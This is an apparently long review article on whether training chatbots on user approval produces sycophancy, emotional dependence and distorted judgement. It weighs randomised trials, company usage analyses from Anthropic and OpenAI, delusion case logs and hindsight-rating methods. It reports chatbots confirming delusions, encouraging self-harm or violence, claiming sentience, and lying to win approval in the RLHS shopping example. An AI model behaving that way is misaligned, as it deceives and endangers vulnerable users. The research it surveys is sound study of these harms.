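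Ratings from the last session would still have favoured warmth, though, and preference training can turn a small preference into a strong tendency. If the gap had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have closed after about 12 more sessions, but nobody tested this. Some developers already use ratings from experienced users. OpenAI's thumbs-up data for GPT-4o came from people using ChatGPT, many of whom were presumably past their first impressions.

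Asking people a different question would have made more difference than waiting. They found the warm and cold settings about equally helpful throughout the four weeks. If annotators could judge only helpfulness, without being influenced by their enjoyment, training a model on their choices would do little to make it warmer. This supports Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view that developers should ask annotators how well an answer meets a standard.

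People liked the moderately warm setting ($\lambda = 0.5$) best and were put off by the warmest, perhaps because it showed more emotion than they expected from a machine. Attachment and the wish for future AI companionship also peaked at the moderate setting. A developer who adjusted a model's warmth to maximise ratings could therefore unintentionally choose the level that creates the most attachment.

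Commercial models may already be close to that level. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a $\lambda$ of about 0.28. Training on approval could have caused the rise, but developers could also have deliberately chosen friendlier personalities. The trial can't separate these explanations, because the researchers set the warmth themselves and did not train a model on participants' ratings.

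### How much dependence did the trial find?

Kirk and colleagues also looked for individuals whose liking and wanting had diverged. They fitted one trend line to each person's ratings of the chatbot and another to the person's weekly sadness. In 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness rose, which they describe as signals of dependency formation. Both rose in 45% and fell in 18%, while in 14% liking rose and sadness fell.

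The 23% includes people who had cold chatbots. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm setting instead of a cold one, one more will show the pattern. Together with their reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25% of people with warm settings showed it, compared with 21% of people with cold ones. So most of the people who showed the pattern with a warm chatbot would probably have shown it with a cold one too. The difference was larger when the topic also changed. Roughly 27% of people showed the pattern with a warm chatbot that discussed emotions, compared with 18% with a cold one that discussed politics.

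These figures are weak evidence of dependence. The main classification used only the direction of each trend, so a tiny drop in liking counted as much as a large one. The average rise in sadness came mostly from the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good, and they might have felt similar sadness at the end of an evening class. The figures also can't show whether anyone was unable to stop, because the researchers set the timetable and paid people to keep to it.

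The trial also compared warm chatbots with deliberately distant ones, so the gap between a warm chatbot and an ordinary one may be smaller than 6 points. The warm settings were more sycophantic, too. On standard tests, the model's sycophancy score rose steadily with $\lambda$, from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5 (the trial used only values between −1 and +1). Some of the attachment may therefore have come from the chatbot agreeing with users rather than from its friendliness.

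Most of the evidence is self-reported, so Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money, but 44% did it. The rate was highest at the moderately warm setting but also high at the coldest, so the warm and cold settings did not differ significantly overall.

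About 44% of people said goodbye after a month, compared with about 28% after a single session. The paper describes this as twice as likely, but that figure is an odds ratio (2.02), not a ratio of the two rates. The researchers didn't assign people randomly to the month-long and single-session studies, so part of the difference could come from who took part. The single-session study is a better test of warmth itself. In it, warmth made no significant difference to people's interest in AI companionship a month after the conversation.

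The topic of conversation sometimes affected people more than the chatbot's behavior did. Discussing emotional topics instead of politics raised reliance by 8.6 points, compared with 2.7 for warmth, and also increased people's interest in future AI companionship. Some of the dependence blamed on preference training may therefore come from what people discuss, since many would confide in a patient chatbot even if it weren't warm.

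Kirk and colleagues emphasise that the four weeks did not make people measurably healthier, but warm chatbots did no measurable harm either. The confidence interval for their effect on emotional health ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so the trial rules out all but very small average effects. People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that these emotional conversations may have replaced something more useful.

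An average can hide serious harm to a few people, and the trial was not designed to detect such harm. Participants could end any session with a "Report Harm" button, received educational material every week and had a careful debriefing at the end. The study needed these precautions to be ethical, but they also made it safer than using a companion app alone.

### Heavier use

A trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI measured dependence more directly. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence (distress at being apart from the chatbot and feeling a need for it) and problematic use (compulsive use with harmful consequences).

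Most people did not become absorbed in using the model. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, hardly more than the researchers had asked for, although one person averaged nearly 28. After the first week, the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The people who used ChatGPT most finished the month lonelier and more dependent on it. They also reported more problematic use and spent less time with others. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for participants' earlier scores. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more because they were lonely, and adjusting for how lonely they had been at the start wouldn't account for that. The researchers say they can't establish that heavier use caused these outcomes.

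Fang and colleagues assigned people at random to text or voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They report small differences between these groups, some of which disappeared or reversed among heavier users. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but the researchers accept that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

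In an exploratory analysis, people who felt that the chatbot was affected by their emotions and shared them scored higher for dependence. Critics would expect this if emotional mirroring makes people dependent. But Fang and colleagues asked about these impressions only at the end of the month, so people may have become attached first and then seen more feeling in the replies. The researchers treat the finding as a hypothesis for later studies.

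### A companion app compared with word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a comparison group that was not assigned to use a chatbot, which the MIT and OpenAI trial lacked. The study randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. If talking to a companion replaces human company, the Replika group should have ended up lonelier or less sociable than the word-game group.

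The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. A study of this size could easily miss a small effect, and three weeks is a short time for friendships to suffer. But the result counts against the idea that regular use of a companion app quickly damages most people's social lives.

People who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends. Guingrich and Graziano think this could be how chatbots influence people's social lives. In this part of the analysis, they scored the size of the effect but not whether it was good or bad, so a woman who said Replika had given her the confidence to ring her sister could score the same as one who said it had made her stop ringing. The finding therefore suggests who is most open to influence,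 but not whether the influence is harmful.

### A year on Character.AI

The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 people who had already chosen to use the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439, about a quarter, had stopped using it. People who had used the app intensively at the start were more likely to have continued. Those who had used it mainly for companionship were not, though we might expect them to be if they had become dependent on their companions.

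Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their use in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Zhang and colleagues also found that people who were more engaged with chatbots at the end of the year spent less time with others in person, and that people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers see this as support for social displacement, the idea that time with a chatbot replaces time with people.

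The associations are small. A person whose use was one standard deviation more intense than average spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. Each additional standard deviation of time with people was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of only about 0.02 standard deviations through reduced time with people. Engagement at the start of the study did not directly predict well-being a year later.

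The order of events is also uncertain, because the measures of engagement, time with people and well-being in this analysis all come from the same follow-up survey. Chatbots may have displaced friends, or people who had lost touch with their friends may have turned to chatbots. This is harder to resolve because everyone in the study had chosen to use Character.AI, and there was no similar group of non-users. Nearly two thirds did not complete the second survey, and they may have differed from those who did. According to the subtitle, sustained companionship "predicts" lower well-being "through" lower human interaction, which readers could easily take for a causal finding.

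### Relief from loneliness

Several studies have found that AI companions help people. De Freitas, who led some of this research, summarises experiments in which talking to one made people less lonely. It worked better than watching YouTube videos or writing a journal, and about as well as talking to a stranger, seemingly mainly because people felt heard. Over a week of daily use, the relief came back each day but did not build up.

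In a six-week trial, university students who used an AI wellness companion reported better well-being and less loneliness than those who did not. They also felt more connected to their university, whereas we would expect them to feel less connected if the companion were displacing human contact. In a survey, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from taking their own lives. The survey can't show what would have happened without the app, but even a small chance that they are right is a serious reason not to simply remove such products.

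Another study found that texting daily with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting daily with an AI companion. De Freitas notes that the human pairs had briefly met in person beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. If the result holds, it matters most to people who could find human company but choose the chatbot because it is easier, and it is of little use to people who have nobody to text.

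Longer trials are consistent with these benefits. Kirk and colleagues also found that warm chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points more than cold ones did. This advantage shrank over the month, and the warm chatbots didn't improve people's health. A chatbot might relieve loneliness each evening without preventing it the next day. Someone who returns for that relief still benefits, so the habit alone doesn't make them dependent.

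### Attachment or addiction?

Dependence, attachment and addiction are different things, but researchers often use the words loosely. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by a team led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. The team examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that none had shown true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

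In attachment theory, a person stays close to an attachment figure, turns to it when distressed, draws on it for the confidence to explore the world, and suffers when separated from it. Liking a chatbot or using it often does not meet this definition. Use is problematic when someone has lost control of the habit, lets it crowd out other priorities, or continues despite conflict and harm. By this standard, using a chatbot for reassurance is not a disorder.

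The review shows that attachment and addiction to chatbots remain unproven, but it doesn't rule them out. It is an interpretation of a small number of studies and isn't meant to be exhaustive. The team had also lost the records of its original search, so it reconstructed the selection by checking each study against published records. Even so, its criticism applies to much of the research described here. Feeling sad when a paid study ends is at most one of the four signs of attachment, and wishing to use a chatbot again isn't a sign of addiction.

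De Freitas disagrees about attachment and argues that users of AI companions show all four signs of it. His best evidence is about separation. Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet. They also felt closer to it than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. After Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users' Reddit posts became sadder and expressed a sense of loss.

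The disagreement is partly about how to combine evidence. De Freitas draws the four signs from separate studies of different people, some of them small, and he accepts that the evidence is weakest for the third sign, confidence to explore the world. Someone who wants to see all four signs in the same people in a single study can reasonably remain unconvinced. Both sides can accept that some users of companion apps would suffer badly if they lost access to them.

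Some people do say they are addicted to chatbots. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* covers an analysis of 334 Reddit posts and comments in which users reported that chatbots dominated their thoughts or that they had tried to quit and failed. These accounts fit the clinical criteria better than anything in the trials, but they come from people who chose to post about a problem, so they can't show how common it is. The researchers linked the problem to how easily chatbots give users whatever they ask for. If they are right, flattery is only part of the cause, since a chatbot can provide endless customised stories without praising anyone.

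People may also misjudge their own use. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study of students in which 92.9% showed companionship-like behaviour in their conversation logs, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. Questionnaires could therefore miss emotional involvement that people don't recognise or don't want to admit. The size of the gap depends on how broadly the researchers defined companionship-like behaviour.

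### When reliance becomes overreliance

If reliance is often harmless, researchers need a way to recognise when it becomes harmful. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support and help managing one's feelings. It becomes overreliance when it grows increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces a person's autonomy, for example because they leave important decisions to the chatbot. The researchers chose these criteria because a limit based on amount alone would require someone to decide how much comfort is too much.

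They also distinguish overreliance from harm. The man who was furious with his brother might ask a chatbot's permission before every family phone call, which would be overreliance even if his family relationships were no worse for it. Someone else might rarely use a chatbot but be harmed by following its advice to break off a friendship.

Nguyen and colleagues tested these definitions on 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that were only role-play. Five annotators looked for 14 behaviours related to overreliance and found at least one in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. They found visible harm in 12 conversations (10.5%). No single behaviour reliably accompanied harm. The significance of a behaviour depended on what else was present, such as distress, deference to the chatbot or a lack of other support.

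One relevant message was enough to include a whole conversation, so the 63.2% doesn't show that most users are overreliant. The 10.5% may understate how common harm is, because people don't tell a chatbot everything that goes wrong in their lives. The people who donated their conversations may also differ from those who didn't.

A transcript can show that reliance has become compulsive or exclusive only if it covers a long enough period. Among the 63 donors whose records included usable dates, half had records spanning a few hours or less. A record that short can show a person asking for comfort, but not whether they kept coming back for months after it had stopped helping.

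## What do records of real use show?

OpenAI and Anthropic hold records of far more conversations than the donated chats that Nguyen and colleagues studied, and both have published analyses of how people use their assistants. With these records, the companies can estimate how common a worrying kind of conversation is and what tends to accompany it.

Records of real use can't show that preference training causes manipulation or dependence, because there is no matching set of conversations in which similar people used the same model without that training. Users also choose what to talk about, so a conversation may go badly because of the model, the user's state of mind or events in the user's life.

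### A week of conversations with Claude

The most detailed analysis is *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. Its lead author, Mrinank Sharma, also led the 2023 study of sycophancy in five assistants. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for cases in which Claude might be displacing the user's own judgement.

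They scored three kinds of distortion: of the user's beliefs about reality, of their judgements about what is good or right, and of their actions. If Claude told the man with the unpaid loan that his brother was clearly a narcissist, that would count towards the first. Telling him that he deserved better would count towards the second, and writing the whole message for him to send unchanged would count towards the third.

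To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe". The table combines figures from the paper and from Anthropic's summary of it. The last column covers conversations with signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message they had sent.

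| Kind of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | The user trusts only Claude to say what is right | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

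Severe cases of each kind therefore occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for health and less than 1% for software development. Software came up in about 40% of all conversations, so the low overall rates partly reflect how often people use Claude for coding. An assistant used mostly for personal advice could have a much higher rate.

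The figures for severe cases are also less certain than they look, because even a small error rate can greatly distort a count of something rare. One person checked the ratings on 50 conversations, and Opus 4.5 matched that person's rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. This is reasonable agreement, but the 1 in 1,300 figure corresponds to only about 1,140 conversations. If Opus 4.5 had wrongly rated 1 in 200 of the screened conversations as severe, almost half of those 1,140 would be mistakes, and a check on 50 conversations is too small to rule this out. There were also errors in the other direction. In a separate test, the first screening threw out about 12% of the moderate and severe cases. The researchers say the rates aren't precise estimates.

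### Potential and actual harm

Most of these ratings measure the potential for harm. The paper compares this to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about their illness. The doctor could use this power to mislead the patient, but a good doctor uses it in the patient's interest. Similarly, someone who lets Claude plan a career move may be very happy with the result.

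To find actual harm, Opus 4.5 searched the moderate and severe conversations for signs that users had acted on a false belief or regretted what they had done. In one group of about 50 conversations, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote or coached. Many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In another group of about 50, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts of reality. Some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of these beliefs, and most showed no regret.

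The researchers think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. That seems right for regretted actions but is less clear for false beliefs, because a language model had to judge from the user's account alone whether the belief was false and whether the user had acted on it.

When Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality, it usually did so by agreeing too readily with what they already believed, and rarely by making things up. Typically, a user shared a suspicion, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built a larger theory on that agreement. In most of these conversations, the distortion grew over time. This fits the critics' account of how sycophancy harms people, but it doesn't show what caused the sycophancy.

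Anthropic puts more weight on the user's part, saying that these users "are not being passively manipulated" because they ask Claude what to do, or whether they are wrong, and usually accept the answer. On this view, Claude goes along with people who are giving up their own judgement and doesn't push them in any direction. This fairly describes someone who asks for a finished message and sends it. It is less convincing for someone who describes being followed and asks "am I crazy?", because that person is asking Claude to check their beliefs, and Claude hasn't done so if it just replies "CONFIRMED".

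### Signs of dependence

The researchers also rated four factors that might make distortion more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, severe attachment to Claude in 1 in 1,200, and severe reliance in 1 in 2,500. In 1 in 3,900, the user treated Claude as a supreme authority, sometimes calling it "Master". Distortion was more common in conversations where these factors were stronger.

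Some of the conversations rated for reliance show behavior close to dependence. Users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, and worried about running out of messages. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance involved people whose other support had collapsed. In one group of moderately attached users, who described Claude as their only or main emotional outlet, about half said the pattern was a problem but continued anyway.

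However, the researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether anyone kept coming back after they had stopped benefiting. The records also include a kind of reliance that flattery doesn't explain. Some anxious users asked the same question again and again. Claude often told them that they were seeking reassurance, and many agreed but kept asking. A model that had learned only to please people would have been unlikely to point this out.

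### Has the problem grown?

Anthropic keeps conversations longer when users rate them with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers used more than 500,000 of these rated conversations to look for changes between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but remained below 10%. Signs of actual harm also increased that summer, then declined towards the end of the year.

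The way Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 probably doesn't fully explain the increase. The increase roughly coincided with their release but unfolded over several months, whereas a change in the model alone should have caused a sudden jump. Users also talked more about personal matters as the year went on, but this can't fully explain the increase either, because the rates rose within those topics as well.

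The people who sent ratings may have changed, or users may have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their problems. Better models could also have contributed to the rise by making fewer basic mistakes. Suppose that 5 of every 100 rated conversations are worrying and 40 are complaints about simple errors. If a better model eliminates 30 of those complaints, 5 of the remaining 70 conversations are worrying, so their share rises from 5% to about 7% even though their number hasn't changed.

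Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has been declining from one generation of Claude to the next. If so, the increase is hard to explain by models becoming more flattering. It may come from changes in who rates conversations and what they discuss, or from something else, such as Claude's growing ability to write a complete plan or message for someone who asks.

### What users rated highly

*Who's in Charge?* found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than the average rated conversation. This is one of the paper's two most important findings for the critics' case. It held for all three kinds of distortion, and the pattern was consistent across topics, so the difference isn't simply due to people rating personal advice more generously than code.

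Training a model on these ratings alone could therefore make it give such answers more often, though Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it relies on users' ratings in training. The finding is also only an association. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked the tone or a useful piece of information rather than the part that worried the researchers. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

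The researchers suggest that the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". People often let someone else decide, as children do with parents and patients with doctors, and the researchers don't regard this as harmful in itself. Someone exhausted by a divorce may want to be told what to do tonight and still be glad of the advice a year later. Their thumbs-up is then good evidence of what they value, and a model that insisted they decide for themselves would serve them worse.

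Users gave a few of the ratings after the consequences became clear, and those ratings could help decide between these readings. They were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values. But the researchers often identified these cases because users expressed regret, so the low ratings aren't surprising. They do show that users can be pleased with a message when the model writes it but unhappy with it after sending it.

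Users who had adopted false beliefs kept giving above-average ratings. This is a serious problem for anyone who trains on approval. Asking for ratings later wouldn't help, because a person who still believes a conspiracy theory has no reason to rate the conversation lower.

### What the reward model preferred

The researchers also tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would discourage answers that took over the user's judgement. They used a model to generate 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw such answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and Opus 4.5 classified which ones encouraged distortion.

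The researchers used best-of-N sampling to test whether the reward model scored distorting answers higher or lower than others. Either tendency should have changed how often distorting answers were selected as the number of answers to choose from grew, but their frequency hardly changed.

This evidence only partly supports the critics. The reward model did not show the preference that seemed to appear in users' raw ratings, which suggests that training for honesty and harmlessness can partly offset the incentive to win users' approval. But it didn't correct the problem, so a developer couldn't rely on it to train the behaviour away. The test is weak evidence of how often Claude gives these answers, because the prompts were artificial, the judging was inconsistent, and Anthropic also trains its models with other signals.

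It also depends on which answers count as distorting. In one of the paper's examples, a user who hasn't eaten by one in the afternoon and has a report due at five asks the model to "just decide for me". One answer tells them to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives similar advice but says that the user knows their situation best and asks which option seems more doable. The researchers classified the first answer as supporting disempowerment. The reward model scored it 0.84 and the second −0.14. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means people would prefer the first answer about 73% of the time, and it is hard to see how that answer would harm them.

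### ChatGPT's most emotional users

OpenAI's records suggest that emotional use is concentrated in a small group. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, requests for support, the model's use of pet names, and mirroring. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before this project, which also included the month-long trial with MIT.

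Phang and colleagues focused on about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, each of whom had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. Even in this group, most people triggered most of the classifiers rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The most emotional tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

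Phang and colleagues followed these heavy users for up to three months. For most users, the share of conversations that were emotional stayed level or fell, but for a small number it rose. We might expect a rise if ChatGPT were steadily drawing people into an emotional relationship. The researchers say they can't tell whether the model or something else, such as an event in the person's life, caused these changes.

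They also surveyed 4,076 users. Only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, although heavy users were slightly more likely to. Those who saw it as a friend had more emotional conversations, and ChatGPT was more likely to use pet names with them. The pet names may have encouraged people to see it as a friend, or people who already saw it that way may have spoken to it affectionately and received affectionate replies. The survey was voluntary, so respondents may not have been typical either.

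OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The concern is attachment that comes at the expense of someone's relationships, well-being or obligations. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people a week.

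This number is useful for judging how much is at stake, but it isn't a count of people dependent on ChatGPT. OpenAI warns that detecting anything so rare means accepting some false alarms, and that small changes in method can change the result a lot. A single week of data also can't show whether someone has tried to stop, and it could miss people who are attached to the chatbot but didn't mention it that week.

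OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people in any large population have these conditions, so the figure doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused them. To find out whether ChatGPT makes them more common, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it.

The two companies' figures can't be used to rank them, because OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of users over a week, while the 1 in 1,200 for severe attachment to Claude is a share of conversations. Someone who expressed strong attachment in one of 50 conversations with Claude in a week would count as one case in 50 conversations, but as a full case in a weekly count of users. The companies also use different definitions and different models to apply them.

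### When people ask for advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) later measured sycophancy in requests for personal guidance, where it might matter most. The study sampled 1 million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026, leaving about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of these, someone asked what they should do in their own life. Health accounted for 27% of these requests, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%.

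An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance. It checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position under pressure, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, but at these rates they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

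Claude often made the mistake of agreeing that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. It would make the same mistake if it told the man that his brother was a thief. It also helped some people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to. The figure for spirituality is harder to interpret, because it isn't obvious how firmly a chatbot should disagree when someone asks whether a dream was a message from God.

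Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in the other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. Anthropic, Claude's developer, thinks this happens because it trains Claude to be helpful and empathetic, which makes it hard to remain neutral when someone objects and Claude has heard only one side. This explanation is close to what critics say about training, but Anthropic didn't test it with these records.

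The grading method may also explain part of the difference. One of the grader's tests was whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, and Claude can fail that test only if someone challenges it. People who object may also be the ones who most want a particular answer or have the most complicated problems.

The analysis can't show what people did with the advice. In 22% of the conversations, users mentioned that they had looked for help elsewhere, including from friends and professionals, so Claude may have been only one of their sources of advice. Others said they were using AI because they couldn't find or afford a professional. A sycophantic answer is more dangerous for them because there may be nobody else to correct it, but refusing to answer could leave them with no advice.

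### Records of delusions

Company averages give little detail about conversations that go badly wrong. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the complete logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from their use of a chatbot. Many came through a support group for such users, and some had already appeared in news reports.

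The logs contained 391,562 messages. A language model labelled them using the researchers' 28 categories, and its labels agreed with human ones about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. One user, who believed that the chatbot was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while exchanging messages with it.

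When users mentioned suicidal thoughts, the chatbots often acknowledged their feelings, but in a small number of cases encouraged self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them about a third of the time. Conversations also tended to continue for much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship. Moore and colleagues note that such talk might keep people engaged, or people who are already engaged might do more of it.

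These logs show that a chatbot can go along with a delusion for thousands of messages. They can't show how often this happens, because the researchers looked for people who had suffered harm and left out logs without evidence of delusions. The study also had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the 80% figure for sycophancy has anything to do with the delusions. We would need the same measure for people who talked to a chatbot just as much and stayed well.

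Clinical records have a similar weakness. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful part. But psychiatrists see people who are already ill, and someone developing a delusion may talk about it to anyone, including a chatbot. The notes give doctors good reason to ask patients about AI use, but they don't establish whether the illness or the chatbot use came first.

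### What people allege in court

In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI. The allegations included dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide, according to Moore and colleagues. The next month, 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

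The complaints in these lawsuits give only the plaintiffs' account, and their lawyers choose which messages to quote. A court might find against OpenAI because of missing warnings or weak safeguards, without ruling on how the company trained its models. A case that examined the training in detail could be more informative, since courts can order companies to hand over internal documents. Those might show how much weight each reward signal gets, which OpenAI doesn't publish.

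## What can be done instead, and what does it cost?

Developers can make a model less flattering without giving up preference data. They can ask different people to judge its answers, ask users to judge them later, have another model grade them against written principles, or train the model directly against flattery.

### Different raters and later ratings

The simplest change is to rely less on users' ratings of their own conversations and more on ratings from annotators, who have no personal stake in those conversations. In Meta's comparison of datasets, members of the public choosing answers for themselves favoured agreement with wrong moral claims much more than hired crowd workers did. But annotators may not know enough about the person asking to notice unsuitable advice, and they can believe a persuasive wrong answer, as crowd workers sometimes did when judging common misconceptions.

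Another problem is that someone who rates advice at the end of a conversation is partly predicting how it will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction. Asking for the rating later deals with this. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing evaluators the likely consequences before they rate the conversation. After the chatbot answers, a simulated user makes a decision, and a second language model, called the world model, predicts what happens next. Because the decision and its consequences are simulated, no one has to live through a bad decision to produce the data.

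The two kinds of rating estimate different quantities:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

Here $U(s)$ is how well the user's decision turns out if the facts are $s$. An immediate rating averages $U(s)$ over $b$, the user's beliefs after talking to the chatbot. A hindsight rating averages $U(s)$ over $P$, an estimate of the facts that the world model can make without seeing the conversation.

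Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Buying a suitable set is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that one set has 8K and the shopper is 90% convinced, the purchase looks worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase, which is worth 0, so immediate ratings reward the lie. In hindsight, once the shopper knows the set lacks 8K, the lie is worth −1 and the honest answer rates higher.

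Liang and colleagues argue that the world model doesn't have to be accurate, because the chatbot can't raise its score by changing what the user believes. But the chatbot can still influence what the user buys. If the world model wrongly gave the television a 60% chance of having 8K, buying it would score 0.2, and training would reward the chatbot for persuading users to buy it.

The researchers trained two small Llama models to advise simulated users on shopping, restaurants and online courses. With immediate ratings, users became more satisfied during training but made worse decisions. In the main shopping experiment, they eventually did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. With hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and outcomes improved.

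They then recruited 200 people online to shop with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Participants received a product requirement, asked the chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy one. They rated the chatbot twice, before and after buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
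|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after buyers learned the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone who trains on approval. People liked the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the conversation, so a developer with only those ratings couldn't have told which one was misleading its customers. The study was artificial, though, because the chatbots' replies were generated in advance and nobody was spending their own money on something they wanted.

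Television specifications are also unusually easy to check. To rate advice about the man's message to his brother, a simulator would have to predict how the brother would react, and perhaps how the two would get on for years. Liang and colleagues accept that their method needs further development for situations this complicated. The method also barely reduced sycophancy in general. On a standard test, Llama 3 8B's sycophancy score fell from 68.5% to 66.7% after hindsight training, but rose to 70% after training on immediate ratings.

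Hindsight works best when people find out they were misled, so it wouldn't help with the Claude users who still held false beliefs. It also wouldn't help the woman who has learned to love praise for her novel, because she would still approve of the praise.

### Written principles

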